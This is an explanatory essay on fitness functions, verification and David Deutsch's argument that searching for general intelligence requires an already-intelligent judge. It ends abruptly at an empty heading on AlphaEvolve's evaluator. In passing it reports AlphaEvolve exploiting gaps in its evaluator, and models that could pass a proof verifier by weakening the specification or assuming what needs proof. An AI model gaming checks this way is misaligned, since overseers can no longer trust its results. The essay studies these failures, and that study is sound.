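# Fitness functions and the evaluation of intelligence: can a search select for intelligence when no good test of it exists?

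## How search and selection work, and what a fitness function does

A fitness function is a rule that scores each candidate in a search, and the scores determine which candidates are kept. The term comes from evolutionary algorithms, programs that look for good designs by imitating natural selection, but most modern artificial intelligence (AI) relies on a similar score. To build a capable AI system, engineers set up a process that produces many candidates, or many small changes to one candidate, and uses a score to select among them, rather than writing the system line by line. It is an open question whether this method can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do the full range of intellectual work people can. The physicist David Deutsch, among others, has argued that it cannot, because whatever scores the candidates would already need the intelligence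 that the search is meant to find.

### One turn of the cycle

An evolutionary algorithm starts with one or more candidates, often random ones. It makes altered copies of them (mutation) and sometimes combines parts of two candidates (crossover). It then scores every new candidate with the fitness function, keeps the better scorers, discards the rest, and repeats the process with the survivors. The algorithm selects candidates by score alone, without any information about why they scored well.

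A recent example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 67 mathematics problems and introduces the method with a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The puzzle is to draw as many lines as possible between 50 points without making a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. The traditional approach starts from a random graph, adds or removes a line, and keeps the change if it raises the score, which is the number of lines minus a penalty for each forbidden shape.

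AlphaEvolve runs the same loop on programs that build or search for graphs, rather than on the graphs themselves. A large language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, and an evaluator runs each new version and gives it a score. Georgiev and colleagues call this evaluator "the 'fitness function'" and note that the user typically provides it. The system matched the best known solutions on most of the problems and beat them on several.

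Language models have greatly changed the varying step. Classical mutation makes random flips, while a language model makes edits that at least look sensible. The scoring step has changed much less. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) defines these agents partly by a task specification and an evaluator that a computer can run, and someone has to supply both.

### Gradients and rewards

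Training a neural network works differently from breeding computer programs, but it also needs a score. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the usual training procedure in their review of deep learning. The network processes a few examples with known answers, and an objective function measures the error, which is how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with the next few examples.

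Mutation makes a random change and then checks whether it helped. The gradient shows which way to adjust every weight before the step is taken, so this kind of training can handle formulas far too large to improve by random changes. But the objective must have a slope. If the score were only pass or fail, almost any tiny change to a weight would leave the score unchanged, and the gradient would be zero.

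Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and adjusting it towards those that earned more reward. Nobody supplies the right action for each situation, and the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. An evolutionary algorithm can be applied to the same problem by running a whole policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) to the end and scoring it by the total reward. The textbook chapter *Evolutionary Algorithms* points out that this is indirect. Policies that make a bad move in one situation will eventually die off, but the total doesn't show which move was bad. Reinforcement learning can instead update after every action, so it learns the parts of the policy separately.

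### Steering and measuring

"Objective" is the general term for any quantity that a training process or search is set up to increase or decrease. People often confuse the narrower terms below. For the argument about general intelligence, the most important difference between them is whether the number influences the search.

| Term | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness function | A score for each candidate in a search | Steers: settles which candidates survive |
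| Loss | The error that gradient training pushes down | Steers: its slope sets the change to each weight |
| Reward | The number a system earns for its actions in reinforcement learning | Steers: makes the actions that earned it more likely |
| Verifier | A program that checks an output automatically, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests | Steers if its verdict serves as fitness or reward; otherwise only measures |
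| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks for comparing finished systems | Measures, until somebody uses it to choose between systems |

A test set is the plainest case of pure measurement because its results are not used to adjust the network's weights. It consists of examples that the network never sees in training, and LeCun and colleagues explain that its purpose is to check afterwards whether the network can handle new inputs.

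The same number can both measure and steer, though, at different levels. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, set an AI agent to improve the training of a small language model. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together gave an 11% speed-up when Karpathy applied them to a larger model. Within each experiment, training adjusted the small model's weights to reduce a loss. The result at the end measured that run, but the agent also used it to decide whether to keep its latest edit to the training code, so the measurement steered the outer search. Similarly, a company that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score has run one round of selection, with the benchmark as the fitness function.

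### A hidden string of 100 bits

A toy problem shows how much a search depends on the form of its score. A searcher has to find a hidden string of 100 bits, each a 0 or a 1. The searcher may submit any string and receives a score for it. There are 2^100 possible strings, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

Suppose first that the exact 100-bit target scores 1 and every other string scores 0. Theorists call this problem Needle, after the needle in a haystack. In *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, Doerr (2018) gives the proven best strategy, which is to try strings in random order without repeating any. That takes (2^100 + 1)/2 tries on average, or about 6.3 × 10^29. A machine testing a billion strings a second would need about 20 trillion years. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that evolutionary algorithms and hill-climbers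 therefore can't do better. A string with 99 correct bits scores 0, the same as a string with none, so selection can't favor the closer one.

Now let the score be the number of correct bits. The simplest evolutionary algorithm, with one parent and one child, goes like this:

1. Pick a random string and score it.
2. Copy it, flipping each bit with probability 1/100.
3. Score the copy. If it does at least as well as the parent, it takes the parent's place; otherwise discard it.
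4. Return to step 2.

A random string starts with about 50 bits right. If k bits are still wrong, a copy improves whenever it flips exactly one of those k bits and leaves the other 99 bits alone. The chance of that is k × 0.01 × 0.99^99, or about k/270, so the average wait for an improvement is at most 270/k tries. That is five or six tries with 50 bits wrong, and 270 with one bit wrong. Adding up the waits gives 270 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50), or a little over 1,200 tries.

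For a string of n bits, the same reasoning gives roughly e·n·ln n tries at most, where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) recounts how researchers tightened this estimate. The true average is somewhat lower because a copy sometimes corrects two bits at once. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) gives a precise formula, e·n·ln n − 1.8925n + (e/2)·ln n + 0.598 plus an error that vanishes as n grows, which comes to about 1,069 tries for 100 bits. Many of these tries are wasted, since *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Carvalho Pinto and Doerr, 2018) points out that more than a third of the copies are identical to their parent. Flipping exactly one random bit each time lowers the average to about 450.

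Finding the same target takes 10^29 tries or a thousand, depending on how candidates are scored. A search needs a graded score that separates a bad candidate from a slightly less bad one.

Some gradings are better than others. Suppose the score counts correct bits from the left and stops at the first mistake, so correct bits after it add nothing. Finding a 100-bit target then takes about 8,600 tries, based on figures from Carvalho Pinto and Doerr. A grading can also be worse than none. Hwang and colleagues mention deliberately constructed scores for which the simple algorithm needs on the order of n^n tries, while checking every string would take only 2^n. This could happen if the score rises towards the string that differs from the target in every position. The algorithm would climb to that string and could then reach the target only by flipping all 100 bits at once.

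One of the 67 problems on which Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve concerned cylinders that touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching cylinders, but an arrangement in which two cylinders nearly touch scores no better than one in which they are far apart. They used a continuous score based on the distances instead, and the search was faster and got better results. They also report that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles on problems that have no smooth score.

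Whoever wrote the helpful score in the 100-bit example already had the target that the search found, because counting a string's correct bits requires the correct string for comparison. The score also reveals a lot about the target. Doerr recounts a 1963 result of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi that, for a target of n bits, on the order of n/log n random strings and their scores are very likely enough to work out the target with no further search. In the graph puzzle, by contrast, anyone can count lines and triangles without any idea of what the best graph looks like. Much of the dispute is about whether intelligence is more like the hidden string or the graph.

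### Turing's child machine

The idea of reaching machine intelligence by trial and selection is as old as the field. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposes the imitation game as a test of machine thinking and ends by asking how anyone might build a machine that could pass it. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might do the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested programming the mind of a child, which he hoped would be fairly simple, and then educating it.

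Turing did not expect the first child machine to be any good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it was better or worse. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" corresponds to natural selection.

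Turing hoped that the process would be "more expeditious than evolution" for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to spot one sooner. The experimenter also isn't limited to random mutations. If he finds the cause of a weakness, he can probably think of a change that would fix it.

Turing's proposal puts one search inside another. The outer search is over child machines. The inner search is the education of a single machine, since Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "(or some other criterion)". Part of the teaching is recognisably reinforcement learning, with punishments and rewards that make the behaviour just before them less or more likely. Turing thought that rewards alone carried too little information to do all the teaching. He tried this on one machine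 and taught it a few things, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. In both searches, the score comes from a judge. A judge is a person or an AI model whose opinion of an output serves as its score, though in 1950 it could only be a person.

Turing's experimenter thinks of changes and judges the results. Computers now come up with many of the changes, as AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's agent show, although Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert in the problem wrote its instructions. Programs also do much of the judging, but only where a person has already decided what to measure. Karpathy, quoted by Kahn, says his method extends to "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". Turing had no such metric for his child machines. He proposed that an intelligent person watch a machine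 learn and form an opinion of it. For a program to take that person's place, someone would first have to decide what it should measure.

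## The argument that the judge must already be intelligent

The physicist and quantum computing pioneer David Deutsch argues in "Creative Blocks", an October 2012 essay in *Aeon*, that nobody could write a program to replace Turing's experimenter without already knowing how to write an AGI.

Deutsch is sure that AGI is possible. In the shortened version of his essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he derives this from the laws of physics. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process as closely as anyone likes. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do whatever a brain does.

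For Deutsch, the ability that sets people apart is creating new explanations, and an AGI is a program that has it. He takes his account of how people create explanations from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that they guess at an explanation, look for what is wrong with it, and guess again. In 2012 Deutsch wrote that the field of AGI had made no progress in six decades, and he blamed bad philosophy. He thought that only one idea might be missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

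### Three premises

The argument about evolutionary algorithms takes up one sentence of the essay. It concerns the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. Deutsch wrote that anyone who wanted to automate this test would already have to know how to build an AGI, because the judges "need to have the target ability themselves". Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

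1. An automatic search has to score its candidates automatically.
2. If the search is to find general intelligence, the score has to track general intelligence.
3. Only something that has general intelligence can give such a score.

So the search needs a working AGI as its fitness function, and anyone who had one would not need the search.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but a lot depends on the word "automatic". People have general intelligence, so a person could do the judging, as Turing proposed, but it would be slow. If each conversation lasted five minutes, one judge working without a break would need more than nine years to get through a million candidates. The 2012 sentence therefore doesn't rule out a slow search with human judges, or one that uses a program trained to imitate human verdicts, which is roughly how developers now train language models on people's preferences.

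Premise 2 could mean that the score must measure general intelligence itself, or only that it must rise, for whatever reason, as the candidates become more intelligent. Deutsch needs the stronger reading, because many simple quantities might satisfy the weaker one. Premise 3 isn't true of abilities in general, since someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can still check a finished one. Deutsch needs some reason why general intelligence is different.

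The essay has a related argument about dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. Suppose a customer wants a program that produces new explanations of dark matter. For an ordinary program, such as one that converts temperatures, the customer could give the programmers a list of inputs and the correct outputs. But anyone who could list the acceptable explanations of dark matter would already have thought of them, so none would be new. Deutsch concludes that the customer needs a program that can create explanations, and writing that program was the original problem.

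Deutsch's customer, like whoever scores the 100-bit puzzle, must already have the answer. But a list of right answers is only one way to specify what a program should produce, and AlphaEvolve's graph puzzle did not need one. The dark matter argument rules out answer keys, but not a general rule for recognising a good explanation that nobody has thought of yet.

### No fixed criterion of success

Deutsch argued in 2012 that no program could act as the judge. *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, his 2019 essay, adds the stronger claim that an AGI has "no fixed, testable criterion for what shall be a successful output", so a judge would have nothing fixed to measure.

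Deutsch explains this with chess. A chess program has a goal that never changes, and he says that every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from focusing the program more narrowly on moves likely to reach that goal. An AGI could learn to win at chess too, but it could also decide not to win, switch halfway through to playing the most interesting continuation, or invent a different game. A fitness function that counted wins would penalise the AGI for thoughts like these, which a chess program can't have.

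This shows only that a general intelligence might get a low score. A search can still work if it loses some good candidates, as long as the high scorers are usually better than the low ones. The damage is worse if the score pushes the whole population away from the quality wanted. Deutsch gives the example of a school that teaches disobedience, with daily lessons and a test at the end of term. A pupil who turns up and passes has done as he was told, so the test rewards obedience.

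The joke works because disobedience is defined by its relation to whoever sets the test. It's less clear that general intelligence is defined that way, since an obedient physicist can still be brilliant. Deutsch's best reply is that even a physicist who follows orders has to decide which questions are worth asking along the way and what would count as an answer.

That reply rests on Deutsch's account of thinking. He agrees that the pursuit of understanding is a search through a space of ideas far too large to check one by one. But he denies that the search has an objective fixed in advance. "Objectives are ideas like any others", he writes, and people create and revise them as they go. An astronomer might set out to predict where the planets will be, become curious about why they move, and end up judging theories by a standard that she didn't have when she started.

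Deutsch objects to having someone outside the program fix the standard of criticism before the thinking starts. He does not object to variation and selection in general, since conjecture followed by criticism is a kind of variation and selection.

This argument has a gap, though, because how a mind works is a separate question from how to make one. Turing's experimenter could judge every child machine by the same standard and still find one that revises its own standards. The economist Tyler Cowen came close to this point in Marginal Revolution's *How to test for AGI?* (2021), when he asked about enslaving AIs "no more than how nature has enslaved us" to drives such as sex and status. People invent new objectives even though they did not choose those drives.

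Deutsch claims that a stream of imposed rewards would be "poison" to an AGI if it dominated the AGI's decisions, as it is to human creativity. He can say that sex and status influence people without dominating them. But then how much outside reward a mind can take is a matter of degree, and it no longer follows that developers must give up training towards a testable objective altogether.

In the 2019 essay, Deutsch also considers human judges. He imagines a huge internet project in which an AI practises conversation with volunteers until it becomes an AGI. The natural score would be how long a volunteer stays unsure whether the program is a person. This would work only if programs that kept volunteers unsure for longer were closer to being people, and Deutsch sees no reason to expect that. A program could gain a few minutes by making typing mistakes or changing the subject, without being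 any better at explaining anything. The score would be graded, but following it might lead the search somewhere other than an AGI, as in the version of the 100-bit problem where the score rises towards the string with every bit wrong.

This is a better objection to human judging than its expense. Volunteers and computers can get cheaper, but more conversations won't help if the score measures the wrong thing.

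Deutsch thinks that people will know an AGI when they see one, but he adds that "this partial ability to recognize success won't help in creating the successful program". He could be right, because a perfect judge of AGIs who gave every lesser program a zero would give the search no more guidance than it had with the hidden string, when only the exact string scored anything.

Whether the judge would have to give every lesser program a zero depends on whether general intelligence comes in degrees. Deutsch thinks a generally intelligent program differs from lesser ones in kind. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that as a computer program AI is "the opposite of AGI". On this view a better chatbot is no nearer to being a person than a worse one, so a search would have no partial progress to select for.

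However, people's abilities seem to vary a great deal. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast raised this with Deutsch, citing a literacy survey that put 21 to 24 per cent of Americans at the lowest level, unable to do things like add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether such people could really explain quantum computing. Deutsch's 2019 essay suggests an answer. In it he argues that human brains can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that prehistoric people had this capacity but their cultures stopped them from using it. But if someone can have the whole ability and show almost none of it, performance is a poor guide to who has it. This protects the all-or-nothing view but makes it very hard to check.

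### Replies on LessWrong

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI, argued at length about the 2012 essay in a thread titled *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. Several disputed its premises.

#### Humans evolved without a judge

One commenter pointed out that selection has already produced human beings, who can pass the Turing test, even though passing it was never the goal. This challenges the stronger reading of premise 2, because natural selection depended on surviving offspring, not on a measure of intelligence. Another commenter objected that biological evolution and genetic algorithms (a common kind of evolutionary algorithm) are not quite the same thing, "for somewhat subtle technical reasons", but didn't give them.

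Deutsch accepts the example, calling the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought getting started. But he can reply that it doesn't show an engineer what to select for. He believes that early humans benefited from copying their culture faithfully and hardly at all from innovating. On this account, an engineer who scored them on inventiveness would have found almost nothing to reward for hundreds of thousands of years, and the right score was one that nobody looking for intelligence would have picked.

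He also considers repeating the process on a computer, starting from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world. He says that if this succeeded, it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to do it without causing enormous suffering. He doesn't say the search would fail, and his moral objection has no bearing on whether it would.

I think the commenter wins this one, at least against the sentence as Deutsch wrote it.

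Evolutionary search can produce general intelligence, since it has done so once. This leaves Deutsch with a narrower claim, that people cannot produce it by scoring candidates for general intelligence and do not know which other score to use.

#### A score needs only some information

The same commenter also argued against premise 3, using an example from computer science. A halting tester is a program that predicts whether another program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no halting tester can be right about every program. Even so, a very simple scorer can catch some of a tester's mistakes. If the tester predicts that a certain program never stops, the scorer runs that program for a while. If the program stops, the tester was wrong, and if it is still running, the prediction is slightly more likely to be right.

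Selection could therefore breed fairly good halting testers without a perfect one to judge them. The commenter thought intelligence might work the same way, and suggested starting with Go, poker and simulations of hunting and social manoeuvring. The measures would involve guesswork, but they would only have to be good enough. The testers might also compete to trick one another, and the commenter thought it conceivable that this would eventually lead to AGI.

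A commenter defending Deutsch asked only that the search have "some sense of what is more or less likely to pass the test". So both sides agreed that a perfect judge is unnecessary, and premise 3 is too strong as it stands. They disagreed about whether anyone has a good enough score.

The halting example can also support Deutsch's argument. Suppose the scorer runs each program for at most 1,000 steps. A tester could do the same, answer "stops" if the program has stopped by then, and answer "never stops" otherwise. It would get a perfect score while being wrong about every program that stops at step 1,001 or later. Running the programs for longer is an obvious way to make this scoring stricter. Deutsch can reply that nobody knows an equivalent way to tighten a test of general intelligence, so a score that is informative about weak candidates may stop being informative well before the search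 reaches an AGI.

#### A computer can check a theory against data

In another reply, about dark matter, a commenter proposed one program to generate hypotheses at random and another to work out their consequences, compare them with the experimental data, and suggest new experiments. The commenter said this might be very inefficient, but no one would need a list of acceptable explanations. The commenter conceded that a search could not put millions of candidates in front of human judges for a Turing test, but said dark matter was different because a computer could do all the checking. The commenter thus denies premise 3 for scientific explanations and directly answers the companion argument.

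Another commenter in the thread compared the proposal to a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. This objection is about speed, and a graded score could help because one theory can fit the data slightly better than another.

Deutsch's deeper objection is that fitting the data doesn't make a theory an explanation. A theory of dark matter could match every galaxy ever measured by including a separate adjustable number for each one, but it would explain nothing and be no use for the next galaxy. Following Popper, Deutsch holds that no criterion of truth, or even of probable truth, could pick out the good explanations.

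Several commenters thought that Solomonoff induction was such a criterion, or nearly one. This mathematical scheme covers every hypothesis a computer program can express and, among those that fit the data, gives more weight to the simpler ones. The theory with a number for every galaxy would get little weight, because it would need a very long program. No computer can carry out the full scheme, but one commenter said that people had already built time-limited versions that worked.

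In 2012, Deutsch had tried to rebut this kind of answer in advance with an example about calendars. For thousands of days he had seen years that began with 19. Then one day the year began with 20, and he wasn't surprised, because he understood how dates work. A method that only extended past experience would have predicted 19 again.

A commenter answered that this depends on how much data the method has been given. A program shown only the years 1990 to 1999 would get the next year wrong. A program shown every year from 1900 to 1999 could learn that a 9 turns into a 0 and the digit to its left goes up by one, and it would list 2000 as a likely next year. Another commenter, more sympathetic to Deutsch, said the amount of data did not matter, since looking at the calendar every second would not have helped. The problem arises when the process behind the data changes.

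The calendar story is a good argument against crude extrapolation, but a rule that rewards short theories for fitting many kinds of data isn't crude in that way. The dark matter reply shows that a machine can judge some discoveries. Deutsch's better answer is that the commenter's program scores theories of dark matter, while the search is supposed to find a program that can come up with theories. If the search worked, it would find a theory of dark matter and stop. To select for a general ability to explain things, the scorer would have to try each candidate on many problems, and a candidate could do well on all of them and still fail on the next one.

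### Quantum gravity as evidence

By the time he talked with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025, Deutsch no longer took open-ended conversation as a sign of general intelligence, because language models could do it and he did not consider them AGIs.

Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it...* quotes a harder case that Altman put to Deutsch. Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would bring gravity and quantum physics together. The model could also explain how it did so, which problems it had been thinking about, and why it had decided to work on that one. Its output would still look like a language model's. Altman asked whether that would be enough, and Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate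 Test For True AGI*.

Windows Central objected that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. That's a fair objection if AGI means competence at a wide range of work, but it matters less on Deutsch's definition, which is about creating explanations. He also considers the story very important. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". He thinks that nobody can test for AGI the way they would test software, and that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story".

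Deutsch has now accepted a test in the everyday sense, since he described something that a machine might do and agreed that it would settle the matter. But the test would be useless as a fitness function. Almost every candidate would fail, and all the failures would get the same score. Physicists might need years to decide whether a proposed theory was right. And once the theory was published, any later model could learn it.

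The story about motives would be even harder to use. If OpenAI trained thousands of models to solve quantum gravity and kept the best, the winner would have worked on quantum gravity because OpenAI chose the problem. Training could also reward models for telling a convincing story about their curiosity, which would make the story very weak evidence. What Altman described is good evidence only if nobody has selected for it. This fits Deutsch's 2019 claim that people could recognise an AGI without being able to use that recognition to build one.

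His answer does raise two other problems for the 2012 argument. Physicists who had failed to find a theory of quantum gravity would be able to recognise one, so a judge doesn't need to be able to make the discovery it judges. Deutsch can reply that the physicists do have the general ability to create and criticise explanations, which is the "target ability" he meant. He is probably right that judges would need a good deal of that ability for a discovery like this one.

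The other difficulty is harder to answer. A model like GPT-8 would presumably be trained by scoring its outputs and adjusting its weights accordingly, the technique that Deutsch said in 2019 would "have to be dropped". Yet he agreed that such a model would be an AGI if it did what Altman described. He didn't say he expected this to happen, so he hasn't contradicted himself. But if it did happen, his conclusion about training would be wrong by his own standard.

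## Whether recognising an ability requires having it

For a large class of problems, which the theory of computation describes exactly, people can judge a solution without being able to produce one. Premise 3 of Deutsch's argument is that only a general intelligence could score candidates for general intelligence, and much of its appeal comes from the broader, false belief that nobody can judge work they couldn't do themselves.

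### A puzzle with 100 unknowns

A logic puzzle might have 100 unknowns, each true or false, and 150 rules such as "unknown 7 is true, or unknown 31 is false, or unknown 88 is true". A solution must satisfy every rule. There are about 10^30 ways to fill in the unknowns, but checking one takes at most 450 look-ups, three for each rule. A clerk could do that with a pencil in about an hour without knowing how to solve the puzzle.

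The 10^30 figure applies to blind guessing. Good solving programs rule out huge blocks of possibilities at once and usually finish a puzzle this small in a fraction of a second. But on the hardest puzzles, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, while the time needed to check a solution grows only in proportion to the number of rules.

Whether such a puzzle has a solution is a problem in a class called NP. These are the yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For the puzzle, the proof is a solution. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length of the proof and the time to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. A "no" answer need not have a short proof, and the only way to show that the puzzle has no solution may be to rule out every possibility.

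The class P contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve quickly from scratch. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem doesn't need a proof. So a computer that can solve a yes/no problem quickly can also check an answer to it quickly. Most computer scientists believe that for some problems a computer can check a proof quickly but can't find the answer quickly, which is roughly what P ≠ NP means, but nobody has proved this.

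If P ≠ NP, some problems have a fast checker but no fast solver, so a judge could recognise answers that it had no practical way of finding. That would refute the broad belief behind premise 3, but it would not show that general intelligence is one of these problems. The question "Is this program generally intelligent?" belongs to NP only if every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly, and nobody has described such a proof.

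P ≠ NP would also mean that a fast, perfect test is sometimes little help to a search. In the logic puzzle, counting the satisfied rules gives a graded signal, but a search can satisfy 149 of the 150 rules and get stuck where every small change breaks another rule.

People already rely on some answers being much easier to check than to find, without waiting for a proof that they are. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Anyone with a computer can confirm the two factors in a split second, but finding them from the product is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this difference.

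### Work that is easy to produce and hard to check

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people generalise too far from examples like these. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so the lesson is just that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

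His counterexample is the halting problem, from the LessWrong thread about Deutsch. It is trivial to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

A commenter on the post offered a simpler case. Anyone can choose two primes, such as 83 and 97, and multiply them to get 8,051. A judge given only 8,051 must more or less find those primes to confirm that it is the product of two primes. Multiplying two 1,000-digit primes takes moments, but nobody knows a practical way to confirm this from the product alone.

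This is the same arithmetic as in the internet security example, but the judge isn't given the two primes. If whoever made the number also supplies them, the check is easy again. Another commenter made a similar complaint about the halting example, saying that in complexity theory, to verify means to check a proof, and Wentworth's program came without one.

### Sending the work back

The longest reply to Wentworth begins by noting that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The commenter compares the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can easily deliver a twelve-inch pile, and a customer who gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller one instead of checking it with very precise instruments. Likewise, someone who wants a program that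 halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt, such as one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops only if it finds one.

This makes the judge's job much easier. It now has to accept some good programs and no bad ones, rather than sort every possible program correctly. The search can still succeed if the judge rejects good programs that are too hard to follow.

The commenter adds that AI systems could help judges by pointing out things they would struggle to find themselves. For example, finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, but once somebody points one out, confirming it is usually easy, if need be by using it to break in.

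Wentworth later decided that most of his disagreements about AI with Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, come down to this issue. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, which would make it sensible to hand difficult work to AI systems. Wentworth gives this view almost no chance of being right. He says that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find avoidable flaws he had never noticed, which its maker therefore had no reason to fix. One commenter found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether answers are usually easy to check.

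The reply in the original thread was that "this program has no security hole" is a claim about every possible input, so one successful attack refutes it but no number of failed attacks proves it. On this view, reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The defender of checking answered that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either.

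They also disagreed about what would count as evidence. The defender asked for a flaw that stays hard to confirm even after it has been pointed out, and had looked for one in a contest where entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, but the tricks were easy to recognise once explained. The other side replied that people would mostly fail to notice hard-to-confirm flaws even if they were common, and offered juries as indirect evidence, since jurors hear lawyers point out the flaws in each other's cases and are still notoriously unreliable.

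A flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, and this may be enough for a manager who delegates work and can live with a few mistakes. An evolutionary search needs a stricter check. Candidates with flaws that the judge misses can score well and leave copies, even though no candidate is trying to fool anybody. After enough rounds, the search has explored such flaws as thoroughly as an enemy would.

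Georgiev and colleagues saw this happen with AlphaEvolve. Some of their problems required a condition to hold everywhere, for example that a function never goes below zero. The evaluator could test only a finite number of points, so a function that dipped below zero only between them would pass. The system sometimes exploited such gaps.

### Verifier's law

In his July 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He defines "easy to verify" by five conditions. A computer-checkable proof, a new diet and an essay meet these conditions to very different degrees.

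| Condition | Proof | Diet | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly, if the aim is a long and healthy life | On the facts, but not on the quality |
| A check takes seconds | Usually | No, it takes years | No, checking the facts can take longer than writing the essay |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with a large group of people for each diet | Only with many readers, or with AI judges |
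| The check closely tracks quality | Yes, if the theorem is stated correctly | Poorly, because people differ and don't stick to diets | Poorly, because readers disagree |
| Solutions come in a ranking, from worse to better | No, a proof passes or fails | Yes | Yes, by each reader's taste |

Wei gives diets and essays as examples of work that takes longer to check than to produce. Anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that diet is good for people would take years.

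His evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. He also says a benchmark that failed any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because tasks that are hard to verify rarely become benchmarks. The law is still a useful guide to where a search can tell better guesses from worse ones. Finding the factors of a 2,000-digit number meets the first four conditions perfectly, but a nearly right guess gets no credit, and the problem remains practically impossible.

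Proofs have the same weakness. Wei addresses it by averaging over many problems, so that a model that proves 30 theorems out of 100 scores higher than one that proves 20. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score, and training has no more guidance than a search for the hidden string.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, derived a graded reward from a pass/fail verifier. They trained language models to write programs together with proofs that the programs work. The verifier breaks a claim of correctness into many small obligations, such as proving that the program never reads past the end of a list or that every loop ends. When a proof fails, the verifier lists the obligations it could not confirm, so Ma and colleagues rewarded the model for the weighted share it did prove.

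The obligation about loops deals with the halting problem in the way Wentworth's critics suggested. Each loop must have a quantity that falls on every pass and can't fall forever, such as the number of items still to read in a loop that reads a list from start to finish. The verifier therefore doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary program stops. It rejects any program without such a quantity, even one that would stop. A proof of this kind also covers every possible input, so a model can't pass by behaving well only on the inputs somebody thought to test.

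A model could still pass the verifier without solving the task, by weakening the description of what the program has to do or by telling the verifier to assume what needs proof. Ma and colleagues therefore fixed the description and the list of obligations in advance, and scored any attempt that tampered with them below a partial proof that left them unchanged. On a benchmark of Dafny programs, training with this reward raised the share of coding tasks that ended in a verified program from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent. Otherwise identical training with a pass/fail reward raised it to 71 per cent.

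A verifier can also rely on an answer key. Wei points out that a competition maths problem becomes trivial to check once somebody has the answer. *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes such problems from those that can be checked without a key, and argues that without one, checking a competition answer is almost as hard as working it out. An answer key fits Deutsch's dark matter argument well, because whoever wrote it already had the answers. But developers who train on a key want a model that can solve problems for which they have no key, and no one needs to have solved those in advance.

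### AlphaEvolve's evaluator

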